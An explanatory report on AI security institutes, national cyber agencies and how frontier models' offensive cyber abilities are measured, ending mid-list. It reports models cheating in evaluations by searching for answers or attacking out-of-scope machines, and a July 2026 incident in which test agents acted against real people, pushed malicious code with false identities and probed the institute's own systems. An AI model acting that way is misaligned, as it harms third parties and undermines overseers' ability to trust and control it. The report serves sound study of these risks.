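# The role of AI Safety Institutes in cyber-defence guidance for organisations

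## AI Safety Institutes, cyber agencies and the guidance organisations receive

An AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Among other things, the institutes measure how well a model can break into computer networks, a skill as useful to criminals and hostile states as to the people who protect those networks. Separate, older bodies called cyber agencies advise companies and public services on protecting their computer systems. The institutes' test results are directly relevant to that advice, but governments did not create them to give it, and how much the institutes should contribute to it is disputed.

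### Origins, names and powers

The UK government set up the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Until then, governments had little information about AI models beyond what developers chose to disclose. SC Magazine UK reports that Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wanted the institute to develop the means to govern advanced AI and understand its risks. The US Department of Commerce announced a counterpart the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST, the US institute's testing built on President Biden's executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments by leading developers. Its early agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI,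 two makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the name fitted the institute's focus on AI risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government announced a new team on criminal misuse at the same time. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave political reasons, complaining in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise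 of national security".

The two institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model for hacking ability in December 2024, before either dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick kept cybersecurity on the short list of "demonstrable risks" that CAISI was to examine. Thian reads the British change as a turn away from reliable and ethical AI and towards security and crime, but the change was smaller for cyber work than that reading suggests.

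The US body has since changed its name again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now lists almost the same tasks under the new title. The centre's published evaluations carry the earlier abbreviation, CAISI.

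Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation would change this. They cite September 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. CAISI also works by voluntary agreement. "We're not going to regulate it," Lutnick said of AI models, in remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Still, by May 2026 CAISI had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The institutes also have no authority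 over companies that merely use computers, so they can only recommend how those companies should respond to attacks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Canada, Singapore and South Korea also have one. None of the organisations in these five countries is a regulator. Singapore's is based in a university and South Korea's in a public research institute. France's brings together several existing bodies, including the national cyber agency, and has no legal structure of its own.

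The two leading institutes differ considerably in resources. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the government moved responsibility for it from the technology department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same article reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. This is CAISI's most serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from its tests. It still releases some work, including a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system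 gives its user, on which NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

Three senior CAISI officials are to start reporting to the White House's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could soften or bury findings to suit the industry. Others expect the change to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The change also matters for cyber defence because it would put the testers under the official who coordinates national cyber policy.

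### What a cyber agency does

The national cyber agencies of the UK, the US and Australia are the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), respectively. They work to protect their country's computer systems, whatever tools an attacker uses. They warn of attacks under way, help victims, and publish cyber-defence guidance, which is advice on how to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. Sims, in *Security Matters*, calls the NCSC the UK's national technical authority for cyber security and notes that the government expected AISI to build on the NCSC's expertise.

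An institute therefore hires mainly machine-learning researchers and people who can design tests, while a cyber agency employs incident responders, network engineers and analysts who follow particular groups of attackers for years. The agency's staff know which flaws intruders used last month and what a hospital's IT department can realistically manage. Institute staff may know how a model behaves weeks before the public sees it.

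The institutes and the cyber agencies also differ in their access to classified information. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, and the ACSC belongs to the equivalent Australian service. CISA sits in the Department of Homeland Security and draws on intelligence that other agencies collect. CAISI's published remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified environments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce that brings CAISI together with experts from the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service.

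The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and AISI are working out together how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave CISA, the Treasury and other agencies tasks ranging from new cybersecurity guidance to a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates standards.

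### The kinds of document

Arguments about "guidance" often run together documents that have different authors and different force.

An **evaluation report** records what an institute tested and how the model performed, but it gives network managers no actions to take. In the December 2024 exercise, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes found that OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking puzzles with ten tries at each, while the best comparison model solved 35% (*US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test*, 2024). Specialists from CISA and the NSA read the records of o1's attempts and commented on how realistic the puzzles were. The institutes cautioned against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

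A **threat assessment** is a judgement about who is likely to attack, by what means and how soon. Cyber agencies write these partly from secret intelligence and publish versions that protect their sources.

**Voluntary guidance** recommends actions, but nobody checks whether organisations take them. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a piece that AISI wrote with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. AISI's site has only a summary, and the full text is on the NCSC's site, where security staff are more likely to look for it.

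In a **certification scheme**, an outsider checks an organisation against a fixed list of requirements. The UK's scheme, Cyber Essentials, is backed by the government and dates from 2014. Each certificate lasts a year. The scheme covers firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malicious software. At the basic level, the organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's machines.

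The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework serves larger and more critical bodies, such as water companies, hospitals and government departments. It describes outcomes under four objectives: managing risk, protecting against attack, detecting incidents and limiting their effects. Operators must show that they achieve the outcomes but can choose how. Regulators of essential services use the framework to judge whether operators meet their legal duties, though it is not itself law.

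A **technical standard** is an agreed specification that suppliers and customers can write into contracts. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is the usual example. CAISI's remit includes helping industry develop voluntary standards, and its parent body, NIST, writes widely used cyber-security frameworks, including a Cyber AI Profile.

A **binding directive** is an order that CISA can issue to federal civilian agencies but not to private companies. In November 2021, CISA issued one that set deadlines for the agencies to fix vulnerabilities on a public list of those that attackers already exploit.

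### How they reach one company

A hypothetical English manufacturer of pump parts has 200 employees, two of whom look after IT, and a contractor runs its email and servers. Nobody there has heard of AISI. AISI's evaluation of a new model would affect the company only indirectly, if at all, when the NCSC changes its guidance or a security supplier adjusts a product. Threat assessments may reach the company through a trade association's newsletter or a question on its insurer's renewal form.

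Guidance comes mostly through the contractor, who reads the NCSC's pages because several clients rely on the contractor to do so. A large customer requires a Cyber Essentials certificate before it will place its next order, and another customer, an aerospace group, asks for ISO/IEC 27001. CISA's directive has no force in the Midlands, but its list of exploited vulnerabilities is public, and the contractor uses it to decide what to fix first. If the company sells pumps to a water utility, the utility's contract terms include some of the requirements that its regulator places on it under the Cyber Assessment Framework.

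The law may come to affect the pump maker indirectly, through its contractor. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulation to medium-sized and large firms that manage other organisations' IT, and the Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that ministers are considering whether to strengthen the bill and the wider regime against AI-related risks. The pump maker itself would still not be regulated. It responds mainly to commercial pressure, which backs the certificate and the standard, and AI institutes write neither of these.

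### How an attack proceeds, and what stops it

Suppose a criminal group targets the pump maker. An employee might type a password into a fake login page, or the device that lets staff connect from home might have a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker can use) that the contractor has not yet fixed. Either would give the group access to one account or one machine.

Access to one machine is seldom enough to do serious harm, so the intruder looks for other machines on the network, collects passwords stored on the first one, and tries to obtain an administrator's rights, which give access to nearly everything. This can take hours or weeks. The intruder then pursues the goal of the attack, which might be to copy the company's designs, encrypt its files and demand payment, or halt the production line. Institutes test models on individual steps and on the whole sequence.

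Four basic controls affect the stages in different ways. Patching means installing updates that remove known vulnerabilities. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. Network segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them. Monitoring means collecting activity records and having someone look at them.

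| Control | Entry | Wider access | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Closes known flaws in machines that face the internet | Closes flaws that turn an ordinary account into an administrator's | Little direct effect |
| Multi-factor authentication | Makes a stolen password insufficient | Hinders reuse of an administrator's password | Can protect backups from deletion |
| Network segmentation | Little effect | Confines the intruder to one zone | Keeps an infection in the office away from the factory floor |
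| Monitoring | Can reveal an unusual login | Can reveal scanning and new administrator accounts | Can reveal mass copying or encryption, often late |

Each control has gaps that another has to cover. A patch is available only after someone has found the flaw and the supplier has written the fix. Multi-factor authentication does not stop an intruder who gets in through a flaw in the remote-access device and never needs a password. Monitoring requires someone who can respond to an alarm overnight, and the pump maker would have to pay for that. If these controls fail, recovery depends on backups that the intruder could not reach.

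Cyber Essentials concentrates on the first stage. It requires companies to install fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days and to use multi-factor authentication on cloud services, but it does not require continuous monitoring, which the Cyber Assessment Framework covers. A certified pump maker could therefore be hard to break into but slow to notice an intruder who got in.

### Four views of the institutes' role

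Some people think the institutes should measure what models can do and leave the guidance to the cyber agencies, which know both the attackers and the organisations under attack. Others want the institutes to write or co-write the guidance, because they understand the models best and see them earliest. Some would share the most useful findings only with selected defenders, because publishing them would also inform attackers. Others think organisations like the pump maker already have enough advice but lack the money, staff and time to act on it.

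## How the institutes measure a model's ability to attack networks

An institute's contribution to cyber-defence guidance is limited by the quality of its tests. In a cyber evaluation, staff build a target, give the model ordinary security software to attack it with, and record how far the model gets. The score depends on the model and on the tools, computing time and number of tries that staff allow. Published scores are therefore comparable only if these conditions match, which they often do not.

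### From access to a working agent

Evaluators first need the model, which developers supply under voluntary agreements. CAISI's agreements also waive the terms of service that would otherwise stop its staff from probing for security weaknesses, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Evaluators need no agreement to test an open-weight model, because they can download its public files and run it on their own servers.

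A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it has to run commands and see the results, so evaluators write a program, called a scaffold, that turns the model into an agent. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes describe how this works in their report on OpenAI's o1. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it may use and a record of its actions so far. The model replies, the scaffold converts the reply into a command, and a sealed-off virtual computer runs it. The scaffold then adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model finds the answer or uses up its allowance.

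The institutes give a model much the same tools as a human security tester uses: a command line, a programming language, a file editor and a standard collection of security programs. Getting a model to use them properly takes some work. The early version of o1 that the two institutes received had trouble formatting its commands, so staff ran it on practice tasks, reviewed the errors, adjusted the instructions and then reran the full set. Without such adjustments, a low score might reflect flaws in the scaffold (the instructions and software around the model) rather than the model's ability. Even so, the institutes expected users to find better ways of working with o1 after its release, since users would have far longer to experiment.

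Staff also arrange to test the model with some of its safeguards off. Developers usually surround a released model with classifiers, separate programs that block requests or replies that look dangerous. If these blocked most of the test tasks, the score would reflect how strict the classifiers were, not what the model could do if someone got round them or the developer relaxed them. The institutes want to measure the most that the model can do, so developers let them test it without the classifiers. The results therefore describe a more dangerous configuration than the public can use. The model may still refuse some tasks, because CAISI leaves in place any tendency to refuse that the developer has trained into the model itself. The institutes test safeguards separately, by sending harmful requests to models configured as the public gets them and recording how often the models comply.

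### Token budgets

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and evaluators cap how many an attempt may use. An agent uses tokens quickly because the scaffold resends the whole record of the attempt at every step. Once the record has grown to 100,000 tokens, a hundred further steps use ten million. When the record becomes too long, AISI's scaffold has the model summarise the earlier steps and continues from the summary.

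Small token budgets had little effect on test results while models tended to get stuck early and stay stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that this changed around November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a security company, each gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual. The newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

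AISI found that success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Those budgets are between four and five doublings apart, so each doubling adds five or six points. Someone who saw only the 5% result might dismiss a model that deserved attention. Runs at the 50-million limit were also affordable, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of an evaluation's expense comes from running many tasks and repeating each one.

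For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing success as a curve across budgets. The high end shows what a well-funded attacker might achieve, and the low end shows what someone with little money could do. The researchers, most of them at AISI, kept their methods deliberately simple and regard the results as a lower bound, since a determined attacker could build a better scaffold. A score at one fixed budget can understate the newest models most, because they gain the most from extra tokens.

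### Attempts, scores and error bars

Models' outputs are partly random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times from a fresh start. AISI now usually runs five attempts at a puzzle and, for the latest models, ten at a simulated network.

Two common measures summarise the attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, while Pass@10 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten tries. On the public puzzles in 2024, o1's 45% was a Pass@10 score, and its Pass@1 score was 35%. Pass@10 is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and Pass@1 to an attacker whose first failure would raise an alarm.

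Scoring is mostly automatic because a puzzle has a single correct answer and a simulated network has milestones that the evaluators' software can detect. In AISI's recent cyber tests, the scaffold reports to the agent whether it has completed the task but gives no feedback on partial progress.

A model can still pass an automatically scored task without using the skill that the task is meant to test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cases in which models broke the rules of a task or went outside its scope, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the wrong machine. Every model that AISI examined sometimes tried this without being prompted. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety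 institute tried to cheat*. These figures are minimums because the detection software could miss cheating.

Asking models whether they had cheated did not reliably reveal it, so AISI staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. AISI knows of no successful cheating in the figures it has released. According to NIST, CAISI reviewed its own old transcripts and did find successful cheating, including by models that had looked up published walkthroughs of hacking puzzles. Private puzzles are less exposed to this problem than public ones, but outsiders cannot check them.

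Evaluators usually express the remaining uncertainty as a standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if they repeated the test with a different sample of similar tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model solved 39.3% of 285 puzzles, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The true rate on puzzles of that kind is probably between 33% and 45%, a range of about two standard errors either side of the score. CAISI would need about four times as many puzzles to halve the standard error.

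Tests on simulated networks give much rougher figures because each model gets only ten attempts. If a model succeeds in three of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A difference between three successes and two is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better.

Error bars also leave out the effect of the test's design, as the two institutes warned in their o1 report. CAISI's assessment of 8 July 2026 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. A joint assessment by CAISI and AISI, published on 23 July, gave it 24% on the same test. The difference is nearly three times the standard error in the first assessment.

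### Capture-the-flag suites

A capture-the-flag task is a small, self-contained system with a deliberate weakness. An agent that finds and exploits the weakness can read a hidden string of characters, the flag, which proves it succeeded. AISI's suite has 95 of these tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests, UK AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI sorts them into four difficulty tiers, named for who should be able to solve them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Expert tasks require about ten years' experience. Irregular and another security firm, Crystal Peak Security, helped build the advanced tasks, which range from analysing compiled programs to breaking weak encryption.

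The format suits repeated measurement because each run takes few resources and the flag makes the score hard to dispute. However, it tests one skill at a time, and the agent can assume that a solution exists. An intruder in the pump maker's network could not assume this, and would also have to decide which of many machines to focus on.

Models have moved up the tiers quickly. In December 2024 the UK institute gave o1 ten tries at each of 47 challenges from an earlier, smaller set. o1 solved 79% of the non-expert challenges and 46% of the apprentice ones. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That figure is an average over five runs per task, each with up to 50 million tokens.

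OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. The Decoder reports that it averaged 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error, so the claim that GPT-5.5 overtook Mythos Preview on these tasks is weak. Both models lead GPT-5.4 by a much wider margin. Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two accounts, which is also small for tests of this size.

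The suite is becoming too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 solved about 99% of the practitioner tasks, and every current frontier model has been able to solve all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. Only the expert tasks still separate the strongest models, and once they solve nearly all of those, their scores can barely rise even if the models keep improving.

### The cyber time horizon

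A model's cyber time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Readers who have never seen the tasks can understand this measure more easily than a success rate alone.

To calculate it, evaluators need an expert time for every task as well as the model's results. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, made the approach well known with software tasks. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applies METR's method to hacking, by fitting an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to success rates at different task lengths. One way to write such a curve is

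p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time an expert would need. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose that a model's results fit a curve with h equal to 60 minutes and b equal to 1. The curve then gives these success rates:

| Time an expert would need | Model's success rate |
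|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so a horizon quoted without its success rate is almost useless. These times are how long the tasks take an expert, not how long the model can keep working. The model may take much more or less time than the expert.

AISI publishes the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. That result applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. To show the uncertainty, it recalculated each model's horizon a thousand times from random selections of tasks and runs, and plotted the spread.

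AISI chose the low token limit so that it could compare models released at different times. But the method works only if models fail some tasks. In the example above, the position of the curve depends on the falling success rates. If the model had solved every task, the data would show only that its horizon was beyond the longest one. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with the low limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The upper ends of their estimated horizons are therefore very uncertain, and without the limit AISI could not calculate horizons for recent models.

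The horizon is good evidence that models have improved a great deal, and AISI uses it to estimate how fast. It is much weaker evidence of exactly how capable the latest models are. The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

### Cyber ranges: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

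Real intrusions take many steps, and an early mistake can make later steps impossible. To test whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with an attack path. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has about 20 machines divided among four subnets, or separate sections of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

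The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to explore, gain access to more machines and finally reach a protected database. In the pump maker example, the range covers what the criminals do after they have broken in. A score on The Last Ones therefore does not measure how well a model would do at getting in.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack path, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and reported that the model completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI made ten attempts with each of these two models at the full token limit but only five with several older models, so comparisons with the older models are less reliable.

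Mythos Preview's average combines complete attempts with shorter, failed ones. The three complete attempts account for 96 of about 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged roughly 18 steps each. When Mythos Preview failed, it got little further than Opus 4.6 did on average. Its main advantage was that it sometimes got past the point where other runs ended, and those are the runs that matter to a victim.

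GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. The Decoder reports that it did so in two of ten attempts, while AISI's later post on time horizons reports three of ten. Neither figure shows a real difference from Mythos Preview's first result. Both models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, so they would probably have completed more runs with a larger budget.

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a plant. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview finished it. Both got stuck in the ordinary office-type systems that come before the industrial equipment, so their failure is poor evidence that models are bad at attacking industrial controls.

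In May, AISI reported better results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had provided. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anyone relying on the April result would have missed the improvement because the model's name had not changed.

Neither range had defenders, security software to block the agent, or a penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. AISI is now building harder ranges with active defences.

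### CAISI's methods and published evaluations

CAISI has relied more on collections of separate tasks, and used two of them to assess GLM-5.2. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build a working attack. CAISI reports what share of 16 graded signs of progress the model achieves, so partial success counts.

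The two tests produced different rankings:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks from known flaws, while GPT-5.5 was slightly better at the puzzles. Any ranking of "cyber capability" therefore depends on which tasks the evaluators include and how they weight them.

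CAISI combines results across the tasks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. Solving a task that most models fail raises a model's estimated ability more than solving one that nearly all of them solve. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

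This lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests. On the combined scale, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The scale shows clearly which existing model a new one resembles, but it does not directly show what either could do to a network, which is easier to see from The Last Ones.

To help make the test fair to GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the model on CAISI's own servers with the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check its installation. For the American models, it used versions with the external safeguards disabled.

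The two institutes combined their methods in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of The Last Ones and finished it once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. By then, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The range was becoming too easy for the leading models three months after the first success. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, whereas the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

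CAISI has not published most of its 40-plus evaluations. Those it has published since its 2025 renaming cover DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all of them Chinese, and include American models mainly for comparison. A security manager who wants a government test of the leading American models will learn more from AISI's separate accounts of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The incident of July 2026

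On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a range test. Agents had been acting on the open internet against real people and organisations. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI disclosed the incident that August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. It switched off the developers' classifiers and gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its acceptance, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI's investigation has found no resulting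 real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often agents behave like this. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because some later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on real people rather than characters in an exercise.

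AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own choices. Nobody had told the agents to avoid real targets, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Agents also overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

A week before the discovery, AISI had already described, in its post on cheating, a model that was given an accidentally impossible task and used an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test system. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

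Since then, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Such access was previously standard in this kind of work. The institute is adding finer controls on what agents in its ranges can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. It is also reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. In September, AISI published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The US centre has issued key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST.

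Under the tighter controls, an agent can reach only approved sites, so it may perform worse than it would for criminals, who can give it access to the whole internet. Scores from before and after the controls were tightened may not be strictly comparable, even for the same model on the same range.

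## The view that institutes should measure and cyber agencies should write

Few organisations employ anyone who knows enough about token limits, scaffolds and the absence of defenders in tests to read an institute's scores correctly. On one view, the national cyber agency should interpret the scores for them. The institute would measure what a model can do and publish the result, and the agency would decide what organisations should do about it. The UK mostly works this way, and most of the evidence for and against the arrangement comes from events there in 2026.

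### The case for dividing the work

The UK government set up its institute to supply evidence. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says the institute's research is meant to inform policy at home and abroad. A paper published by the UK Parliament adds that the institute would not determine regulation and would work with existing organisations "to avoid duplication".

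Ministers kept to this view after the institute was renamed. Kyle wrote in 2025 that the institute would build scientific evidence for policymakers, and noted that the NCSC's role as technical authority covers AI. On that description, the NCSC was already responsible for dealing with attacks that use AI, so a second adviser was not needed. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's role was to deepen understanding of frontier AI risks and make their evaluation more rigorous.

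AISI has taken a similar line. Until December 2025, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's press release for that report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes it as "not intended to make policy recommendations". In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* itself, AISI also told readers not to treat the results as a forecast, because its tests leave out some of what determines a capability's real-world effect. Given this caution about its own results, AISI is not the obvious body to tell a hospital how to run its network.

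The best argument for the division is that good advice depends on much more than the model, including which attacks are common, why they succeed and what the victims could realistically have done. The NCSC learns this from casework, whereas testing a model cannot show which attacks are most common or most damaging. In April 2026 the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (Tabahriti, 2026). Richard Horne, its chief executive, said that criminal threats such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for payment, were still the most common risk to organisations, while the most damaging attacks increasingly came from states.

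Suppose AISI found that a new model was far better than its predecessors at breaking weak encryption. If most intruders still got in with stolen passwords, the pump maker should still spend its next pound on multi-factor authentication. Advice based on the test alone would set the wrong priority, even though the finding was correct.

A second argument is that organisations need a single source of guidance. If AISI told the pump maker's contractor to install urgent updates within a day and the NCSC allowed 14 days, the contractor would have to choose between them and would probably pick the easier deadline. Other authorities already treat the NCSC as that single source. In a joint statement on frontier AI, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury referred financial firms to the NCSC as "the UK's technical cyber authority".

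The AI Security Institute (AISI) also sends people to the NCSC for guidance, even when it has relevant experience of its own. It once used AI models to search its own cloud systems for weaknesses and found several settings that needed correcting. It published the exercise as a case study. Rather than write its own list of questions for defenders, it referred them to the NCSC's ten questions to ask before using AI to find vulnerabilities.

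The third argument is that writing guidance could make people trust an institute's tests less. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it was making claims about a model it was also selling. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* reports that some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, warned that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat. AISI could help because it had run its own tests and had nothing to sell. If it also had to persuade companies to spend more on security, readers would have some reason to suspect it of exaggerating.

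This third argument is weaker than the other two. AISI's existing advice has not visibly biased its tests, and leaving the guidance to the NCSC does not make AISI independent of the government. Ministers use AISI's findings in their own campaigns, and in the letter described below they praised it as the most advanced capability of its kind in any government.

### From finding to advice in April 2026

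Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI published its evaluation within eight days, including the first complete run of The Last Ones. AISI ended its account with four basic precautions: regular security updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. It referred organisations to the NCSC's website and Cyber Essentials for anything further.

On 15 April Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, relied on AISI in three sentences:

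- AISI's testing had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model assessed before.
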